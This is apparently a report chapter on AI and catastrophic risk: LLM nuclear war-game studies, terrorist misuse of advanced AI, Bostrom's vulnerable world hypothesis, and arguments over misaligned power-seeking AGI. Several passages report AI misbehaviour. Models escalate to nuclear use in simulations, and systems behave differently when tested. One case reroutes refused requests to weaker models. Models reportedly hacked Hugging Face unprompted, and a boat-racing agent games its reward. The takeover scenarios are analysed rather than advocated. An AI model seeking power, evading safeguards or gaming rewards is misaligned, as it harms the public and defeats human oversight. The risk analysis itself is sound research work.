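A machine does not need much intelligence to launch a missile. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders, is a precedent for automating such decisions. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. A state that expects to lose its leaders in a surprise attack could use it to keep its threat of retaliation credible. Research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, mentioned in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggests that automated threats may be more credible because people have less control over them, but this lack of control would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

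AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions by giving advice than by controlling the weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but people already use AI to support military decisions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that AI can improve warning and targeting but also create new weaknesses and raise the risk of accidental escalation.

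An enemy might manipulate the AI, for example by feeding it misleading data. AI may also miss things that people understand intuitively. Rendall and colleagues report Payne's argument that a system designed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

Faster weapons and faster analysis could also leave leaders too little time to check a warning. Suppose that a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years, and that a real attack is likely only once in a thousand years. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. Leaders with an hour to decide could check the alarm against other evidence or telephone the other side, but if they had only five minutes, they might have to trust the machine. A human decision-maker can prevent a mistaken warning from leading to a launch, but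 only with enough time and confidence to doubt the warning.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, behave in simulated conflicts. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models. In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The 27 possible actions ranged from negotiating trade agreements to launching nuclear weapons. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

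Instructions can greatly change such results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version with a small model and scored actions from −2, for steps such as peace talks, to 60 for a nuclear attack. When they told the model to consider de-escalation before acting, the average score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks stopped. Making its answers less random reduced the score by up to 48%. Both precautions are simple and useful, but an official who wanted support for an attack could presumably push a model toward escalation just as easily.

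Payne tested three newer models in 21 crises between two imaginary nuclear powers. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, featured in 95% of the games. The models differed considerably:

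| Share of each model's games with | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. Testing it only without a deadline could therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

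The rules encouraged some of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. A state could therefore win by launching first, which is what second-strike capability is supposed to prevent. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* also objects to the game's random accidents, which could only make actions more aggressive. These accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both attributed to GPT-5.2 in the table, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

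Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers but used it in under 2%.

Part of the contrast with Payne comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. Real crises also involve many decisions, so a small chance at each one can add up to a substantial risk.

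The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study were also unstable. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The language a model reasons in can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models one decision in an invented conflict where the enemy could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

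### What simulations can show about real decisions

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models but not about how people would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats in much more detail than how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, to make their threats credible, and express their doubts in private.

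A comparison with people would help show whether the models are unusually aggressive, but Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a war game about the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

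Simulations may also misrepresent how the models would behave. Fixed options can exclude sensible answers, such as a conditional offer to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A military would also add instructions, documents and tools of its own, which could make the model more or less cautious.

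The experiments give officials a good reason not to rely on a single answer from a model. They provide much less evidence about the probability of nuclear war, because a model's advice matters only if it changes what leaders do. Rivera and colleagues warn that people could come to follow such advice with little thought, but their experiment could not test this because it had no human decision-makers.

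### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

AI could also strengthen deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite James Johnson, Sarah Kreps and others for the possibility that AI would be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that distort human judgement, and so might make wars that begin with a misunderstanding less common. It could also help states monitor arms control agreements, and Johnson suggests it might make nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack.

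Better warning systems are a plausible example. Suppose AI reduced the false alarms in the calculation above from one every ten years to one every hundred, without missing any attacks. About 91% of alarms would still be false, so leaders would need time to check them, but they would face a tenth as many false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds that AI could help with planning and maintenance and strengthen human oversight.

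Some of these benefits conflict with each other. AI that helps inspectors locate missiles could also help an enemy target them, while AI that hides missiles better makes limits on their number harder to verify. The critique of Payne's accident rule suggests that AI systems run by a third party might one day check or veto a launch, but not start one. This could stop a mistaken attack. But an enemy who gained control of the veto could also stop retaliation, so a state might refuse to depend on it.

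AI could also make deterrence more secure if better ways of hiding weapons arrive before better ways of finding them. If better ways of finding them arrive first, even a temporary gap could be dangerous, and states in a race would have less time to close it.

### Commitments to human control

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that people would remain in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan.

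The nuclear powers' promises of human control differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, and the Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026. When Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in November 2024, they affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This narrower wording could allow AI to produce the warning, the analysis and the list of options if a person made the final choice. Russia said in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition.

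The United States says it will keep a human "in the loop". In American military usage, this means that a weapon can attack only targets that a person has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can only stop an attack that the system has already chosen. The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks between the major ones on how to enforce the principle. Limits on AI would also be hard to verify, because an inspector could see an officer at a control panel without knowing how much the officer relied on a machine.

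Israel and North Korea are the two nuclear-armed states missing from the list. North Korea may have the stronger motive to automate, because its arsenal is small and its leaders have reason to fear a surprise attack aimed at them personally. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's nuclear command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch it.

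## How terrorists and lone attackers could use superintelligence

The threat of nuclear retaliation does little to deter a cult that welcomes the end of the world or a lone attacker who plans to die. Whether such people could use superintelligence to threaten humanity depends on their motive, means and opportunity.

### Who would want to destroy the world

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complains that writers on existential risk mention "terrorists" and "psychopaths" without asking which of them would want a global catastrophe. As a test, Torres asks who would press a "doomsday button" on purpose if everyone on Earth had one.

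Most terrorists would not. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2016) points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Most governments also need a living population to rule. To want extinction, people must accept their own deaths and want everyone else to die too. Torres thinks that some people in the following groups might press the button:

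- *Apocalyptic believers* hope to bring about the end of the present world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected a third world war that its own members would survive.
- *Misanthropic environmentalists* think that nature would be better off without people. In 2010 James Lee, who wanted people to stop having children, took a gun and explosives into a Discovery Channel building near Washington. Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone.
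- *Lone attackers* act on private grievances. The two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 had also planted bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria.
- *Extreme negative utilitarians* hold that the only moral aim is to reduce suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart observed that this seems to require destroying humanity, since the dead do not suffer.

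These cases show that people have wanted destruction on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would kill everyone if they could. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed only themselves. *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to doubt that even Aum wanted extinction. It cites interviews in which members told the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer that they hoped to survive a nuclear war and hold power in Japan afterwards. One of the Columbine attackers did write in his diary that he wanted to kill mankind, but a teenager's diary is poor evidence that he would have done so given the power.

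In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later separated such people's aims from their motives. They may want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. The aim affects which weapons would attract them. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to end industrial society but not the species, and he valued wild nature, so a weapon that destroyed the biosphere would have defeated his purpose. An environmental group called RISE planned to kill everyone except a small group who would repopulate the Earth, so it would have needed a weapon its own members could survive.

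People who want to kill everyone are therefore rarer than violent extremists, but in a population of 8 billion, many people can share even a very rare motive. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. One in a million would be 8,000 people. Nobody has measured the actual number, and some people who would destroy a city might not want to destroy the world.

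### Terror and error

People could also press a doomsday button by mistake. In one of Torres's examples, only 500 people in a world of 10 billion have one. If each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given decade is about 99%.

Torres chose the 1% figure for illustration, but careful people have accidents. Workers in well-regulated government laboratories have mishandled dangerous viruses, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic may have begun with a laboratory mistake decades earlier. Even if police identified every violent extremist, they would not prevent such accidents.

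Attackers can also make mistakes. An attacker who wanted to kill thousands might release a disease that killed millions, and a cult planning to release a disease on a chosen day might accidentally release it early. The number of people who could start a global catastrophe may therefore be much larger than the number who want one.

### Whether states and companies are more dangerous

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the search for individuals who want to kill everyone focuses on the wrong people. He calls the organisations that create global dangers "agents of doom". CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big technology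 companies and the fossil fuel industry. They have far more power to end the world than any cult does, though none of them wants to.

*Who shapes global risk* describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson that supports Kemp's emphasis. A biological attacker must complete a series of steps, such as developing a plan, testing it and avoiding arrest. If there are five steps and a lone attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. A government laboratory with an 80% chance at each step would succeed 33% of the time. One such laboratory would be as dangerous as about 33,000 lone attackers, if its government wanted to carry out the attack.

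That condition matters because governments have strong reasons not to release a plague that could kill their own citizens. Torres's 2023 chapter therefore proposes combining the two approaches, using Kemp's account to explain who creates dangerous technology and Torres's to explain who might use it deliberately. The combination is especially important for AI because companies sell it to the public. Unlike a nuclear missile, an AI system that a well-meaning company spent billions of dollars to develop could be rented by an attacker.

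### Whether terrorists could threaten humanity's survival

Terrorists have never come close to causing an existential catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, ask whether terrorists ever could. They think biological weapons are the only existing weapons that might allow a small group to do it directly, because a disease can spread by itself. A nuclear bomb would devastate New York, but terrorists are unlikely to obtain enough bombs to threaten humanity. Even an engineered disease would have to overcome natural barriers and medical defences. Experts disagree about how soon biotechnology could make that possible.

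Terrorists might also cause a catastrophe without having such a weapon themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe several indirect routes:

- They could trick nuclear-armed states into fighting each other, for example by making an attack look like the work of a rival government.
- They could sabotage a defence just when humanity needed it, such as a mission to divert an asteroid.
- They could frighten governments into banning research that would have helped to stop a later pandemic, or into neglecting other dangers for years.
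- They could provoke a reckless response. A government might release a superintelligence to hunt the terrorists, remove its safeguards to save time and then lose control of it.

Most of these routes require extraordinary skill or luck. Sabotaging an asteroid mission might take only one sympathetic employee, but it would end humanity only if a large asteroid were about to hit. Provoking a nuclear war would require a tense crisis and leaders who reacted as the terrorists hoped. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that existential terrorism is possible in theory but extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. They add that AI could lower the barriers considerably.

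### What superintelligence would add

One of those barriers is the need for helpers, since a catastrophic attack currently takes several skilled people. Kallenborn and Ackerman find some comfort in how few ideologies could persuade a whole group to end the world. Recruits can also lose their nerve or go to the police. A superintelligence that followed orders could do the skilled work itself, so a lone attacker would no longer have to persuade anyone.

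In the five-step example, if AI raised a lone attacker's chance of completing each step from 10% to 50%, the chance of success would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32. If AI helped with only three of the steps, the chance would be 1 in 800, so the two steps it could not help with would still make success much less likely.

Vold and Harris describe AI as one link in a longer causal chain. A person who asked an AI system to invent a virus would still have to make and release it, and the police could stop the attack at either point. They also warn that automated systems connected to weapons would attract malicious actors. An attacker who gained control of such a system could skip many of these steps. A superintelligence that directed automated laboratories and factories could also leave very few steps for people to carry out or interrupt.

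Terrorists would first have to get a superintelligence. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that this would be hard if building one took a huge data centre, and much easier if it took only a laptop. In 2026 leading developers rely on huge data centres, so a cult is very unlikely to build the first superintelligence. But the cult could still steal a copy, rent access or recruit an employee of the company that built it. Copying software is far cheaper than creating it, so the danger would grow once the first superintelligence existed.

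Some attackers would not need a superintelligence to obey them. Most users would regard losing control of it as a disaster, but an omnicidal attacker, who wants to kill everyone, might welcome the loss of control. Such a person could succeed by removing the safeguards and letting the system pursue some other goal incompatible with human survival.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All the evidence about AI and attackers concerns systems well short of superintelligence, and for biology it is mixed. In a 2025 study by Active Site, AI chatbots did not clearly improve novices' performance in laboratory work. A common explanation was that the novices lacked "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing experiments. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues read the participants' conversations with the chatbots for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that wrong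 advice from the chatbots was often another reason. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do with current models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity experts may rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. But correct advice does not guarantee success, and only a new trial with human participants could show how much the better advice helps.

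Companies have also reported attempts at misuse. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, Anthropic disrupted five cases of AI use between December 2025 and August 2026 that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was limited, partly because the company's safeguards had kept the researcher from using its most capable models.

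One of these cases was linked to a military research institute and another to a state-associated laboratory. The research also had possible medical uses, so the cases do not prove that anyone planned an attack. They fit Kemp's view that well-resourced institutions deserve at least as much attention as lone amateurs, though a company can report only the misuse it notices.

In September 2026 the Irish Times reported a University of Cambridge study which found that members of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. This shows that terrorists will try to use commercial AI for violence despite the companies' rules, but not that AI has brought them anywhere near a weapon that could threaten humanity.

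The evidence is more worrying for hacking, which requires no laboratory skills. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about AI's hacking abilities in 2026, and that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July without human direction. No terrorists were involved, but an unskilled person with access to such a system could do what once required an expert. Hacking would be unlikely to kill everyone unless it led to something else, such as a nuclear war or a long failure of the systems that supply food and power.

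Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that a major biological incident could happen within a year. This is one person's judgment, not a measured probability. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own. It says the more immediate danger will probably come from AI that makes each part of a person's work on such a project easier.

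### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A future invention might make it easy for terrorists to destroy civilisation, even if none could do so today. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

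Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. In his scenario, governments could not have kept the secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have discovered it too. Nor could they have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later, some people would have used these bombs to destroy cities.

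The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
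- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no invention ever threatened humanity with extinction.

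In a "Type-1" vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, would probably devastate it. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be, and vice versa. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, one successful group would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

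A "Type-2a" vulnerability arises when technology gives powerful states an incentive to do enormous damage, even if no one has unusual motives. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which both sides could easily track each other's missile submarines, so that fear alone might have led to war. AI that weakened second-strike capability could create the same situation. Bostrom also suggests that a race to superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability.

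Superintelligence could make the world more vulnerable to both lone attackers and governments, but the two threats call for different remedies, because police who might stop a lone attacker could not stop their own government from launching missiles.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers or anything else. Kallenborn and Ackerman offer some evidence that skills are spreading, since student teams now do genetic engineering that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do several years earlier. But this is evidence of what people are able to do, not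 the evidence of harm that Hanson asks for. Even if the data showed no rise in harm, that would be limited reassurance, because a single invention could suddenly change the trend.

### The arithmetic of wide access

Suppose that a million people have access to a dangerous AI system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it for a successful attack. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is

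1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

With an average of one success a year, some years would have several and about 37% would have none. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, but here the people who act intend harm.

The one-in-a-million figure combines motive with ability. It could mean that 1 person in 10,000 would attempt an attack and that 1% of attempts would succeed. The million users would then include 100 would-be attackers. Changing these assumptions gives very different results:

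| | At least one success in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 would-be attackers, no extra defence | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Half as many would-be attackers | 39% | 99% |
| Defence stops 90% of attacks that would have succeeded | 10% | 63% |
| Defence stops 99% of them | 1% | 10% |
| Only 10,000 people have access | 1% | 10% |

A defence that stops 99% of attacks reduces the danger as much as taking access away from 99% of users. Even then, the chance of a successful attack within a century would be about 63% if nothing else changed. Such a defence may still be valuable if it gives people time to develop a better one.

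The results also depend heavily on the assumption that each user succeeds or fails independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attack is possible at all, and that if it is, each user has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of succeeding. Each user's average chance is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one success in a year is now only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the attack is impossible and everyone fails. Over ten years it is still about 10%, instead of almost 100%. However, if the attack is possible, about ten users would succeed every year, so the worst outcome is much worse.

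Defences can also fail all at once. Suppose 100 attacks a year would succeed without any defence. If a defence has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through in a given year is 63%. If the defence stops every attack in 99 years out of 100 and none in the other, that chance falls to 1%, but all 100 get through in the bad year. A society might survive several small failures but not a hundred at once. The right defence therefore depends on how much damage one attack can do.

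Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives (the "apocalyptic residual") would reduce the overall Type-1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, also because of uncertainty about how easy future weapons will be to use. In the table, halving their number cuts the yearly risk by more than a third, from 63% to 39%. But it would make no difference if a weapon were so easy to use that one attacker would be enough, or so hard to use that even 100 would fail.

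### Surveillance and global government

If even a few attacks could devastate civilisation, and the attackers do not fear punishment, governments would have to prevent nearly every attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that could do this. Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious activity. When it detects any, a human officer looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

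Domestic surveillance would not be enough if attackers could work in a country that refused to take part. It also would not stop states from attacking each other, and Bostrom acknowledges that governments with more control over their citizens might fight worse wars. He therefore thinks the world would also need global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous conflicts and make every state control its own territory.

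These measures might have to be ready before anyone knows which invention makes them necessary, because a scientific article could reveal an easy method of mass destruction and the authorities might have only days to respond. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system early but leave most of it switched off.

One objection is that whoever switched on the standby system could become a tyrant. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times may be safer than one built in panic after an attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman give a historical reason to fear such panic, since the Nazis used the 1933 Reichstag fire to justify taking complete control of Germany. But the same example also counts against keeping a system on standby, because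 a future Hitler would find it already built, and the independent bodies might not stay independent for long.

The danger that surveillance leads to permanent global tyranny is especially serious by Bostrom's own standards. Such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, while the devastation that surveillance is meant to prevent might not be. Suppose that without surveillance there is a 20% chance of devastation this century, and that one case in ten would permanently ruin humanity's future, making the existential risk 2%. Surveillance that prevented all such devastation would still increase the existential risk if it had more than a 2% chance of leading to permanent tyranny. People who care most about preventing deaths might still prefer surveillance, because devastation would kill over a billion people.

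False alarms would be another problem. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotting mass destruction, and the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of innocent people, it would flag 8 million of them, or about 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With this error rate, ten times as many innocent people would be imprisoned unless human officers could clear most of the people flagged.

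Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that existential risk researchers need to account for the dangers of exceptional measures meant to prevent catastrophes. Hanson similarly warns that policies designed for very unlikely extreme cases may turn out badly. Bostrom does not give an overall verdict on whether the world should adopt these measures. His argument gives a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, but that reason is only as strong as the evidence that a black ball is likely and that milder measures would fail.

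### Defensive technology and restricted access

One milder approach is to develop protective technology faster than dangerous technology, which Bostrom calls "differential technological development". Better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks would help against terrorists, laboratory accidents and natural diseases, without anyone having to watch what people do at home. AI can help too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a start-up that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

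Superintelligence could greatly strengthen defence if responsible governments had it before attackers did. But attackers need to find only one weakness, while defenders may have to produce equipment and medicines for billions of people. Bostrom warns that protective technology is not a lasting solution if it remains much easier to destroy than to protect.

Another approach is to limit who can use dangerous tools. As of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind vet users before giving them access to advanced biological capabilities. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Bostrom recommends background checks in some laboratories, and notes that screening people works best soon after a discovery, when only a few specialists can use it.

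People have already got around restrictions on AI. In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform helped users evade regional limits and, when Claude refused a request, sent it to other models with weaker safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned with new identities. Attackers may also be able to rebuild restricted tools. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce biological AI tools from limited public information. The better agents become at this, the less protection developers gain by keeping such tools private.

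Safeguards don't have to be perfect if attackers must get past several. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND recommends combining restricted access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. If four safeguards each stopped 70% of the attacks that reached them, fewer than 1% would get through all four. In the first example above, this would reduce the yearly chance of a successful attack from 63% to 0.8%. The benefit would be smaller if one trick, such as a false identity, defeated several safeguards.

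For the systems of 2026, several imperfect safeguards seem better than universal surveillance, because the evidence does not show that lone attackers can already cause a global catastrophe. The case for more drastic measures would be stronger if tests showed that AI could guide novices through every difficult step. Restricting access would be easiest if a superintelligence ran only in a few closely guarded data centres. But restricting access would leave the most powerful AI in the hands of the governments and companies that Kemp considers the greater danger.

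## Whether making AI obedient makes misuse worse

Limits on access determine who can give orders to an AI system, but the orders are dangerous only if the system carries them out. Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which in the narrow sense means that an AI system tries to do what its designers or users want. A superintelligence fully aligned in this sense would not turn against its owner, but it might help its owner attack everyone else.

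Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this as a dilemma: misaligned AGI could take power from humanity, but aligned AGI could give malicious or reckless people the means to do terrible things. They define AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people, so their argument is largely about superintelligence.

### If the system is misaligned

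The argument that misaligned AGI would probably lead to catastrophe has four premises:

- The system has goals that differ from the ones its designers intended.
- Power and resources help to achieve almost any goal.
- The system is capable enough to take power from humanity.
- A takeover would be a catastrophe for people.

Designers could get the goals wrong without noticing. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that was rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game and learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. They illustrate the premise about power with an AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Even this system could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing power.

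The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that such reasoning leads to extreme power-seeking. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his objection, an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative, and seizing enormous power does not generally promote a goal better than acquiring a moderate amount. Suppose an AI system wants to cure a disease and has a 95% chance of success with one good laboratory. Controlling every laboratory in the world would raise that chance to 99%, but people would shut the system down if its takeover failed. If the takeover had a 90% chance of working, the overall chance of a cure would be about 89%, so the system would do better to stay in its one laboratory.

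Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a takeover would be easy for an AGI that was superior enough. If the takeover had a 99% chance of working, the chance of a cure would rise to 98%. They also think developers have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure" instead of "have fun tonight", and more power nearly always helps achieve such goals. Their reply works best for a system far more capable than people. A takeover might be too risky for a system that was only slightly more capable, and a system with a limited task might gain too little from it.

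Another objection is that AGI might not pursue any goal consistently. Developers often train AI with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This could produce competing habits, each suited to particular situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any AGI could probably plan, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems, and that planning would reveal how useful power is. Even habits could include grabbing power if that had tended to earn rewards in training.

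Bales and colleagues also report the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that only the goals future systems actually develop matter, and that those may not be typical of all possible goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give an argument that does not depend on what most goals require. They compare misaligned AGI to aliens who are about to arrive with the power to enslave or annihilate humanity. Nobody would feel safe just because every theory about the aliens' intentions had turned out to be flawed. The comparison provides a good reason not to build such a system, but it does not show that a takeover would be likely.

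### If the system is aligned

The argument that aligned AGI would also be dangerous comes from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him as saying that such a system "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". The argument also assumes that the system is powerful enough to dominate humanity, that some operator will eventually want something terrible or give a reckless order, and that nobody else can stop that operator. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity should also believe that a person with an aligned AGI could too.

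This kind of misuse depends on alignment, because nobody could set up a dictatorship with a system that ignored instructions. Attackers who want everyone dead are a partial exception, since some might be satisfied with a system that nobody controlled.

Misalignment would also become much less of a danger once researchers had solved the problem, but people could misuse aligned AGI for as long as it existed. Suppose that developing AGI carries a single 10% risk of takeover, and that aligned AGI then carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophic misuse each year. The total risk of catastrophic misuse would pass 10% after 22 years and reach 39% within a century.

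Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, applies the argument to language agents, AI systems that store their goals in ordinary language, which people can read and change. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) had recommended such systems in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. Yum replies that if this design makes it easier to give AI good goals, it also makes it easier for terrorists and rogue states to give it harmful ones. Even a false belief that alignment had become easy could encourage them to try. Yum concludes that language agents would probably do more harm than good, partly because some of the harm, such as extinction from a biological weapon, would be irreversible.

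In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that there may be a trade-off but rejects this conclusion. Yum's list of possible harms leaves out a takeover by misaligned AI, which is the main harm language agents are meant to prevent. It also includes harms, such as more surveillance, that AI could cause whether or not anyone solved the alignment problem.

Suppose language agents would reduce the risk of a takeover from 10% to 4% but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 5%. If the two could not both happen, the total risk would fall from 12% to 9%. If the risk of misuse rose to 10% instead, the total would rise to 14%. Yum gives good reasons to expect more misuse but does not show that the increase would be large enough to outweigh the reduced risk of takeover.

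### Whether rivals and institutions could restrain the users

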